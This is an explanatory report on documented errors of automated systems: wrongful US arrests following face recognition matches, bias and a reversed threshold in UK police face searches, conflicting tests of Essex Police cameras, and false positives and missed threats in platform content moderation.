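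Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota when police in Fargo named her as a suspect in a bank fraud there. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that an officer apparently relied on the facial recognition match and a comparison with her driving licence and social media photographs. Her lawyer later obtained bank records showing her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She was in jail from July 2025 until Christmas Eve. Fargo's police chief replied that the system isn't perfect, and prosecutors can still refile the charges.

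The table also lists Christopher Gatlin's case, which Biometric Update reported in *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, and Alain Vizcay Osorio's, which led to the Kentucky ruling.

| Person arrested | Search image | Evidence against the match | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Phone photographs of a screen | Lived 300 miles away, no plate-reader record of his vehicles | Overnight |
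| Jalil Richardson | Surveillance footage from a car park | At work, according to time cards | 86 days |
| Angela Lipps | Surveillance video | Bank records from Tennessee | About 5 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | Blurred frame of a man in a hood and medical mask | Victim first leaned towards another man | About 17 months |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Clear frame from a bank camera | At work in Nebraska, looked different from the suspect | 15 days |

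The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 15. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Dillon's case, names 14 people arrested since 2019. It does not include Osorio or Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after an alert from a casino's system. Cases can also take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but news outlets did not report the case until April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists gave a lower count of at least nine documented cases by March 2026.

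As with the Waymo school bus incidents, these counts do not give an error rate, because nobody has published how many face recognition searches US police run or how many arrests follow.

### How a lookalike contaminates a photo line-up

Police often check a candidate by showing a witness a photo line-up, which mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. A line-up is useful evidence when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If that person is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness has no particular reason to pick him.

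A face search removes this protection. If the culprit is not in the database, the program returns as candidates the people who look most like him. The system that produced Dillon's name held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so it could probably find a close lookalike for almost anyone. An officer then chooses fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit. An innocent candidate is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so a witness who picks the closest face is likely to pick him. The search result and the witness's choice are not independent evidence, because both come from the same resemblance.

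The earlier invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 top candidates, 380 were guilty and 620 innocent. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty candidate 60% of the time, making 228 correct identifications. If they picked innocent candidates only 10% of the time, they would make 62 wrong identifications, and 79% of the people picked would be guilty. If they picked innocent candidates 40% of the time because those candidates look like the culprit, they would make 248 wrong identifications. The line-up that police treat as confirmation would then have raised the probability of guilt only from 38% to 48%.

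The ACLU alleges that witnesses wrongly picked the candidate from such a line-up in more than half of the 15 cases. In Dillon's case, the witness had not seen the crime. In Gatlin's case, the victim had a brain injury and repeatedly told police that he could not remember his attackers. Body camera footage shows him wavering between Gatlin and another man before an officer encouraged him to consider complexion and clothing. A judge later threw out the identification. In other cases, officers compared the photographs themselves, which has the same weakness.

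Corroboration has to come from something other than the suspect's face, such as phone location data, payment records or an alibi. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in eastern Kentucky, ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he allowed Osorio to continue his lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence.

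Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a Spanish-language account of the opinion, describes the allegations. A man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in August 2024, and a bank camera recorded his face clearly. Kilmer ran a frame through a face recognition search, which returned a mugshot of Osorio. Both were Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts and features differed. Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and that the men matched, but he did not tell the court that the tool was face recognition. His department's policy did not allow an arrest based on such a result without further investigation.

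Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. No earlier case had specifically prohibited arrests based only on face recognition. Meredith replied that none was needed because any reasonable officer would have known that such an arrest was unlawful. He compared unquestioning trust in the technology to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

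The ruling is narrow. At this stage the judge had to accept Osorio's allegations as true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still obtain immunity if the evidence turns out differently. The ruling also concerns a match with no corroboration. According to published accounts, nobody showed a witness a line-up, so the judge did not have to decide whether a witness's choice of a lookalike counts as corroboration. That question matters for more than half of the ACLU's cases.

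### Police practice or the technology

Vendors and many police leaders argue that the remaining problem is police practice. In each case in the table, officers had already seen reasons to doubt the match or could have found them. The rules in Jacksonville Beach and Florence treated a match as only a lead, and the manual for the system that returned Gatlin's photograph warned that the system needed a high-quality image. Amazon, whose software Gatlin's lawyers say was involved, replied that its terms prohibit police from using face comparison in criminal investigations. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably throw out an officer who brought him a face match as the only grounds for arrest.

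Detroit offers some support for this view. Its police made three of the 14 arrests the ACLU names, the last in February 2023. The ACLU names no later case from the city, which now restricts what officers may do with a match. But three cases are a small sample, and later ones may not be public yet.

The opposing argument is that the technology makes these mistakes likely. A search without a threshold returns a suspect even when the right person isn't in the database, along with a score that looks like a probability. Larger databases also produce more convincing lookalikes. In Reno, a casino's system reported a 100% match between Killinger and a banned customer. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer arrested Killinger even though the name on his valid driving licence was not the banned customer's. The officer suspected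 that someone at the licensing agency was helping Killinger, but later testified that the arrest should never have happened. A former guard at the casino said that up to half of the system's alerts were false, while its security director put the share at about 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

Better training would help, but the task itself is hard for people. The ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% for professional facial examiners in simulated searches. Uber's operator in Tempe was also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and the crash showed that human oversight gives little protection if nobody tests the person and the software together.

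Proper police investigation would have prevented these arrests, but that is not a strong reason to leave the technology alone, because officers in several of the cases ignored existing written warnings. A vendor could remove the percentage from the screen, refuse images below a set quality, and return no candidate when every score is low. These changes would not replace an alibi check, but they would reduce the number of innocent people police need to clear.

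A threshold also hides some culprits whose scores are low because the image is poor, and it makes the demographic differences in NIST's tests more important. A search that always returns 50 faces does so whoever the suspect is, but with a threshold, innocent people from groups with higher similarity scores will appear as candidates more often. British police, who do use a threshold, have had to deal with this problem.

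## The UK police face search: a measured bias and a reversed threshold

UK police can search for an unknown suspect's face among about 19 million custody images, the photographs officers take of people they detain. The images are in the Police National Database, and the search program comes from the company Cognitec. In winter 2023 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned an independent test of the program. The test found that, at some thresholds, searches for Black and Asian people returned innocent people far more often than searches for white people. Police chiefs raised the threshold, then lowered it again after forces complained. The Home Office published the results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of them.

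### How the test worked

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory (NPL) needed photographs of people whose identity it knew, so it used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). London's Metropolitan Police had collected the pictures in 2022 to evaluate another company's program. Some imitated custody images, while others were selfies or snapshots taken with a phone or camera. NPL added a reference photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

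In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's reference photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of them. In another 3,914 searches, NPL left that photograph out, so anyone the program returned was a false positive. The table gives the share of searches in the first group that found the right person, and the number of false positives per 1,000 searches in the second.

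| Threshold | Right person found | False results, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

The row for 0.80 contains the rates that the press reported: 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the average for Black people understates the rate for Black women.

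The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. It doesn't give the threshold, but in NPL's results the figure reaches 99% only at 0.80 or below, so the police threshold was probably no higher than 0.80. Every group gets more false results at lower thresholds. The Home Office said the program was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

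The exact ratios between groups are uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the standard error of their 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if all the false matches came from one person. But the difference between white people and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

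The rates also don't apply directly to police searches. The police database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. It also has a different mix of people. If the mix resembles arrests between March 2020 and March 2022, the database holds about 6 times as many images of Black women as the test did, but about 260 times as many of white people. The false positive rate for white people could therefore rise more steeply, so the ratio between the groups would be smaller but there would be more false results in total.

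A false result harms the innocent person whose custody image the program returns. That person usually belongs to the same group as the suspect. NPL calculated the effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top wrong candidates.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives in the test, but it also made the program find people at different rates: 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. At 0.85 it still found 97% of people overall, and the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. That looks like a good compromise for clear photographs, but police often search with frames from security cameras, doorbells and phones.

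### Why police lowered the threshold again

The journalists Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the decision from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month. The police inspectorate instead dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

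According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but also seriously reduced "operational effectiveness". Forces said that a once effective tactic now returned results "of limited benefit".

At 25,000 searches a month, the change meant that about 10,500 fewer searches a month returned anyone. The lost results were not necessarily all good leads, because some of the people returned were the wrong ones. In NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.90 removed only about 8% of the program's correct matches, so if the police's images were as clear as NPL's, most of the lost results must have been false. But a blurred image lowers the right person's score too, so the higher threshold may have discarded many correct matches. Police could have checked by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the culprit disappeared from the results.

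The Home Office's main defence was that people check the results. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces, and investigators must look for other evidence before they act. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is a reasonable argument for treating a match as a lead, but the American arrests showed that comparing the faces is a weak safeguard against a lookalike.

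Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it earlier.

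Cognitec had a different complaint, that the police were using outdated software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that they were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that the company said later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026 to a retrospective face search (one run after the event on a stored image). Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* probably describes the same case. Police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. One arrest cannot show whether the demographic difference was to blame, because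 face searches return lookalikes from every group.

### The inspection and the replacement algorithm

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on these searches in November 2026. Its findings, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, weaken the arguments that police and the Home Office had relied on.

Police had lowered the threshold to make searches more effective, but the inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches. Many forces lacked the records to work out how much the searches contributed to investigations. Together, forces now make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Two forces made over 25,000 each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

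The human checks were also less reliable than the Home Office had suggested. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of those eligible responded, so the survey may not represent the rest.

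The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. They made 16 recommendations, including better training and a requirement to collect data on outcomes, which future inspectors would need to answer that question.

The Home Office plans to replace the Cognitec program with an algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the new algorithm on the volunteers' photographs from the Cognitec test. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, the Idemia algorithm can search very accurately at settings where its performance does not differ significantly between demographic groups.

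This is encouraging, but Cognitec's program also showed no significant differences in false positives at a setting of 0.85. The benefit depends on whether police keep the new program at such a setting when they search with poor images. The Home Office says police can consider changing the national settings as a matter of "operational policy", so another reversal is possible. The Home Office had expected the new program to be in operation in 2026, but now plans to make it available in 2027.

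### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Essex Police use live face recognition, in which cameras on a van compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The force commissioned two studies of its software, Corsight's Apollo 4. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found that the software identified 89% of people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55 out of 100. University of Cambridge researchers found that it identified 50.7%, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports.

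The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows that NPL also used street footage, so the difference between a laboratory and a street does not seem to explain this.

| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 401 volunteers | 188 actors |
| Location | London and Cardiff | Chelmsford, in Essex |
| Date | July and August 2022 | Between December 2024 and June 2025 |
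| Method | Replayed recorded video through the software | Sent actors past police vans in live use |
| Watchlist members identified | 89% | 50.7% |

NPL tested in favourable conditions. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, and the organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. The watchlist photographs were of custody quality and taken the same day as the video, while a wanted person's photograph may be years old. NPL's results ranged from 84% to 93% over the five days, so conditions matter, but this range of nine percentage points is far smaller than the 38-point gap between the studies.

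The Cambridge trial took place at least partly in the darker months, with live processing and a different camera set-up. Differences in the reference photographs or the software version may also have contributed. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex Police, suggested asking the two teams together why their results differed. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says both studies found that environmental conditions had an effect, but does not explain the gap. Replaying video of the Cambridge actors through the software, with same-day reference photographs, would show how much of the gap comes from the images and how much from live operation.

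Both studies found that the software identified Black men best, but only the Cambridge researchers found a statistically significant difference between groups. Wilding and Booth report that false matches in the Cambridge trial were rare, but that four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If each misidentified person had a 25% chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

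NPL called the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55. Under its rules, a system could qualify if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The test produced only seven false alerts at this threshold, all involving the same three people, which is too few to reveal a difference. At 50, with 21 false alerts, the difference was significant, and Black women had the highest rate. A system is therefore more likely to qualify in a small test than in a large one, and the result at 55 is weak evidence that the software treats the groups alike.

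Essex Police paused deployments after the Cambridge results, then resumed in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55, although the force's web page says the Cambridge study had suggested a lower one. Paul Taylor, the UK's police chief scientific adviser, told the force that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people on NPL's figures, but that this gain might not justify the extra false alarms. He advised against going above 55 because officers would miss more offenders.

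The force's own records cannot show which study better describes its cameras. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 350 correct alerts and four false ones from about 2.6 million faces. The software missed about 43 people on the watchlist during those deployments if it identifies 89% of those who pass, and about 340 if it identifies 50.7%. Nobody knows when a wanted person walks past unrecognised, so measuring the misses requires a trial with people whose identity the testers already know.

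### The proposed law on independent testing

The UK has no law specifically about police face recognition, so forces rely on common law, data protection rules and official guidance. In November 2026 the government announced plans for such a law. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police would have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. A new oversight body could pause deployments.

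An outside body with that power might have prevented the quiet reversal of 2024, but that would depend on what evidence it accepted. Essex Police once planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" based on an NPL test of a different company's algorithm, though each vendor has its own scale for scores. Even a test of the right algorithm would not be enough if police could choose the threshold afterwards. A force could show the Cognitec results at 0.85, with no significant difference in false positives, and then run its searches at 0.75, where 385 in every 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the test database returned someone else. The law would need to require test results at the threshold police use, on images like the ones they search with, and a new test whenever either changes.

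## Documented errors of automated content moderation

Anyone counting moderation errors first has to decide whose judgement of a post to treat as correct, because there is usually no independent evidence of whether a deleted post broke a platform's rules. In face recognition, an alibi or a bank record can provide such evidence by showing that a search returned the wrong person.

### How a platform moderates a post

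When a user publishes a post, a classifier scores it against each rule, such as those on hate speech and threats. A platform can use two thresholds, for example 0.95 and 0.60. The software removes a post that scores 0.97 before anyone reads it, sends one that scores 0.70 to a human reviewer, and leaves up one that scores 0.30 unless another user reports it.

Platforms can change how much they rely on each stage. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely more on users' reports before acting on less severe violations, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). This avoids some false positives, but a post that breaks a rule may stay up until a user reports it.

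A removal can also count against the account. YouTube blocks a creator from posting for a week after one strike (a recorded violation) and for two weeks after a second, and closes the channel after three strikes within 90 days. Meta also counts strikes, but it can close an account after a single violation that it considers egregious. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes this system. (Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions independently.)

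According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, users can appeal except in cases of extreme safety concern, and Meta restores some posts when it notices the mistake itself. But a person may not review the appeal. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes AI handling both the original decisions and the appeals.

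### YouTube with fewer human reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer human reviewers. YouTube could either leave more harmful videos up or let its software remove more videos, including harmless ones. It chose to over-remove, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Platforms face the same choice when moderating text.

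YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos between April and June 2020, up from about 9 million in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals rose much more steeply in some categories, such as violent extremism, where they went from about 260,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

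Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that creators appealed 166,000 removals in the first quarter and 325,000 in the second, while reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled, from about 25% to 50%.

These figures barely narrow down the error rate. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals, but creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and nobody outside YouTube knows how many of the unappealed removals were mistakes. If half of them were, YouTube would have removed about 5.7 million videos by mistake in total. The true number is probably much lower, since creators who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. To find out, YouTube would have had to recheck a random sample of all its removals, appealed or not.

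### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta rechecks samples of its moderation decisions. It estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day, may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its actions against large-scale spam attacks.

Meta now publishes the precision of its content removals, meaning the share that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. For the same quarter, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly 570,000 wrongly removed items a day across both. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of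 June 2026.

Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This is consistent with one removal in ten being wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. The 0.1% figure is small mostly because Meta removes so few posts. For a user whose post was removed, the one-in-ten figure is a better guide to whether the removal was a mistake.

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the US by early 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. This does not show that accuracy improved as much, since a platform that removes half as many posts at the same precision also halves its mistakes. If the share of wrong removals in the US fell from 15% to 10%, roughly in line with the global figures, Meta would also have had to remove over 60% fewer posts to cut mistakes by 75%. Some of the posts it stopped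 removing would have been real violations.

An overall precision figure can also hide poor performance on one rule. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Hypothetically, if Facebook removed 200 million items for spam with 92% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta already calculates precision separately for each rule when it estimates its total number of mistakes, so it could publish the separate figures.

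Meta is replacing its older classifiers with large language models. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, Infobae reports. That would be a modest gain. The company also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, its estimate of how much of what users see breaks a rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the measuring model misses the same violations as the moderating model, they will not appear in the figures. Shared errors also went undetected when testers compared driving networks with one another.

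### Mistaken removals and account bans

In October 2020, Facebook's automated systems removed an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. The platform banned nudity but made an exception for breast cancer awareness, and the post's Portuguese title stated its purpose. The software detected the nudity but failed to apply the exception. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, and the Board later overturned the original removal decision. It recommended that Facebook get better at detecting text on images, tell users when a decision was automated, and let them appeal to a person in certain cases.

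More recent complaints concern whole accounts. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online, lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers in March 2026 after Meta accused her of fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later. In CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, two families describe how Meta closed their daughters' accounts, citing child sexual exploitation. One daughter had used hers to post about her dogs. Meta told that family "We got this wrong" only after the television station intervened.

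The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its first case about an account ban, many from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of sharing child exploitation material. Most of these claims are unverified, and some of the bans may have been justified. Meta's precision figures measure content removals, not account bans, so they cannot be used to determine whether the bans were correct.

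In Germany, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that unexplained bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. Testing that accusation would require the number of bans and mistaken bans for each group, like the figures NIST publishes for face recognition.

Automated moderation can suspend an account because of its activity rather than the content of its posts. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during nationwide demonstrations. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, Meta said that an AI tool connected to the account had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, which looked like bot activity. A day earlier, Meta had blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. A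 perfect text classifier would not have prevented this suspension, so testing the classifier alone covers only part of the system.

### Missed threats and incitement

In 2025 an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board found that Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they had the account reviewed. After that first review, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the threats up. It recognised the threats and closed the account only after a second review.

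Meta had quickly removed another post by the same user, which insulted politicians with an anti-gay slur. The slur was on Meta's list of banned words, which software can easily search for, while one of the two threats contained no intelligible message apart from the picture. This may explain why Meta handled the posts differently, though it has not said how its classifiers scored them.

The user had also received many warnings. Meta had restricted his account ten times in the preceding year, but each time it only stopped him from broadcasting live. He made the threats in ordinary posts, which he could still publish.

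Classifiers also miss cases because they need labelled examples, and many languages have few. The best-known case is Myanmar, where Facebook users spread hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's violent expulsion of them in 2017. The news agency Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. Facebook later agreed with an assessment it had commissioned, which found that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Public hate speech detection models still did especially badly in non-European languages when Tonneau and colleagues tested them on tweets from a single day in 2022.

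### How labels taught classifiers to flag a dialect

The way people label training data can also cause a classifier to make more mistakes with some groups of users. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined widely used collections of labelled tweets. Annotators had marked tweets in the African American English dialect as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these labels learned to treat features of the dialect as signs of offence, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by others.

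Testing on held-out tweets would not reveal this bias, because the same kind of annotators labelled those tweets too. When a classifier flagged a harmless tweet in the dialect, the flag would often match the label and count as correct.

In a further experiment, new annotators who were told a tweet's dialect, or its author's likely race, were less likely to call it offensive. The text was identical, so some of the original labels reflected the annotators' lack of information about the author.

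Later work suggests that better information would not remove the whole difference. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in newer language models, which matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them in hypothetical trials. The study did not test moderation, but as platforms move to such models, they should measure false positives by dialect again.

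### Accuracy depends on whose labels count

Moderators can disagree about whether a violation occurred at all, whereas investigators of a car crash may disagree about the cause but not about whether the car hit someone. The table shows an invented example in which two groups of annotators, A and B, label the same 1,000 posts. Both groups agree that 60 posts violate a rule, only A objects to another 40, and only B objects to another 20. A classifier flags 100 posts, of which 54 are violations according to both groups, 30 according to only A, 4 according to only B, and 12 according to neither.

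| What counts as a violation | Violations | Precision | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A says so | 100 | 84% | 84% |
| Group B says so | 80 | 58% | 73% |
| Both say so | 60 | 54% | 90% |
| Either says so | 120 | 88% | 73% |

The classifier makes the same decisions in every row. A company could report high precision by using the last definition, and a critic could use the third, without either miscounting.

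Scoring a moderation model against annotators' combined labels can greatly overstate its accuracy, because it treats the majority's view as everyone's. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that models on one toxic-comment detection task had an AUC of 0.95 when scored this way. The AUC fell to 0.73 when the models were compared with individual annotators' opinions, after random inconsistencies had been removed from the labels.

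Meta sometimes has two people check a sampled removal and uses a third to break a tie, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This corrects careless errors, but it does not resolve real disagreement. If 30% of trained reviewers would consider a post a violation, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers would do so is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. Removals of such posts would therefore count as correct about a fifth of the time, even though most reviewers would have left the posts up.

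Training reviewers differently also changes the measured rate of violations. Late in 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. There was no sign that users were posting more nudity. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The rule on nudity is fairly concrete, so rules on hate speech probably leave reviewers more room to differ.

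Labelling is also hard because the same words can be abuse, a quotation or reclaimed speech. "Go back where you came from" is abuse when a user writes it to a stranger, but the stranger may quote it to show what happened. Some lesbians call themselves "dykes", a word that others use against them. The Advocate reports that Meta classed a post honouring older generations' lesbian love stories as hateful conduct and removed it, then restored it after the Oversight Board asked about it.

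A moderation decision can also depend on where a picture appears. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. Meta would have removed the picture if the user had shared it as an ordinary post. Because it was the profile picture, a human reviewer's decision led Meta to close the account, on the grounds that the picture expressed the account's identity and purpose. Meta asked the Board to review the case.

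Even after careful review, Meta and its Oversight Board can disagree about whether a post should stay up. Meta left up a faked video of a British local politician, but the Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that it was hate speech against refugees and that Meta had to remove it. Leaving the video up was therefore a false negative under the Board's reading, but correct under Meta's original one.

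Platforms also change their rules. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove content about Antifa and the QAnon conspiracy movement when it appeared with signs of a threat. The company has also been rechecking banned accounts to make sure it is not enforcing policies that no longer exist. A tester who uses old labels after such a change may mark a classifier wrong for following the current rule. Unlike ordinary distribution shift, this can happen even when users keep posting the same things.

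### Is moderation safety-critical?

Most mistaken removals do far less harm than a car crash, and a platform can reverse them, but restoring a post does not always undo the harm. No Kings lost its public page for about 90 minutes on the day of its protests, when it was also encouraging people to vote early. Hanson lost the accounts she used to run her business, and a false accusation of child exploitation can hurt someone even if Meta later apologises.

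False alarms can also take time from people who deal with real dangers. An investigator testified at a trial in New Mexico that AI-generated reports from Meta were flooding child abuse investigators with false claims, according to CBS News. Meta's platforms sent more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the third quarter of 2025. If 5% were false, that would be more than 100,000 false reports in three months.

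Missed threats are much rarer than mistaken removals but can be far worse, because a platform that leaves up a credible death threat cannot undo the harm if someone carries it out. The Oversight Board cites a survey in which over 40% of women journalists reported offline harm linked to online attacks, up from 20% in 2020. The survey does not show how much of this harm faster moderation would have prevented.

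The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that moderation will always involve error, so platforms have to decide which errors to prefer. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes her on this. The decision can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, C₁ the harm of removing a harmless post and C₂ the harm of leaving up a violation. Removal does less expected harm when

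p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If missing a harmful post is as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold for removal is 0.5. If missing a death threat is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless post, the threshold falls to 0.01, while a rule on mild insults might need a threshold of 0.8 or higher. A single threshold for every rule therefore makes little sense. This calculation works only if the classifier's score is a true probability, and people will disagree about how bad each error is.

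Automatically removing every post with a 1% chance of being a threat would delete much harmless speech, so a platform would do better to send such posts to a person quickly. That helps only if the person recognises the threat, which did not happen in the first review of the journalist's complaint. An average precision of 91% does not measure how often reviewers miss threats. Meta could measure this by having independent experts identify the credible threats in a random sample of reported ones, then recording how long each credible threat stayed up and what the first reviewer decided.

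## HateCheck: functional tests for hate speech classifiers

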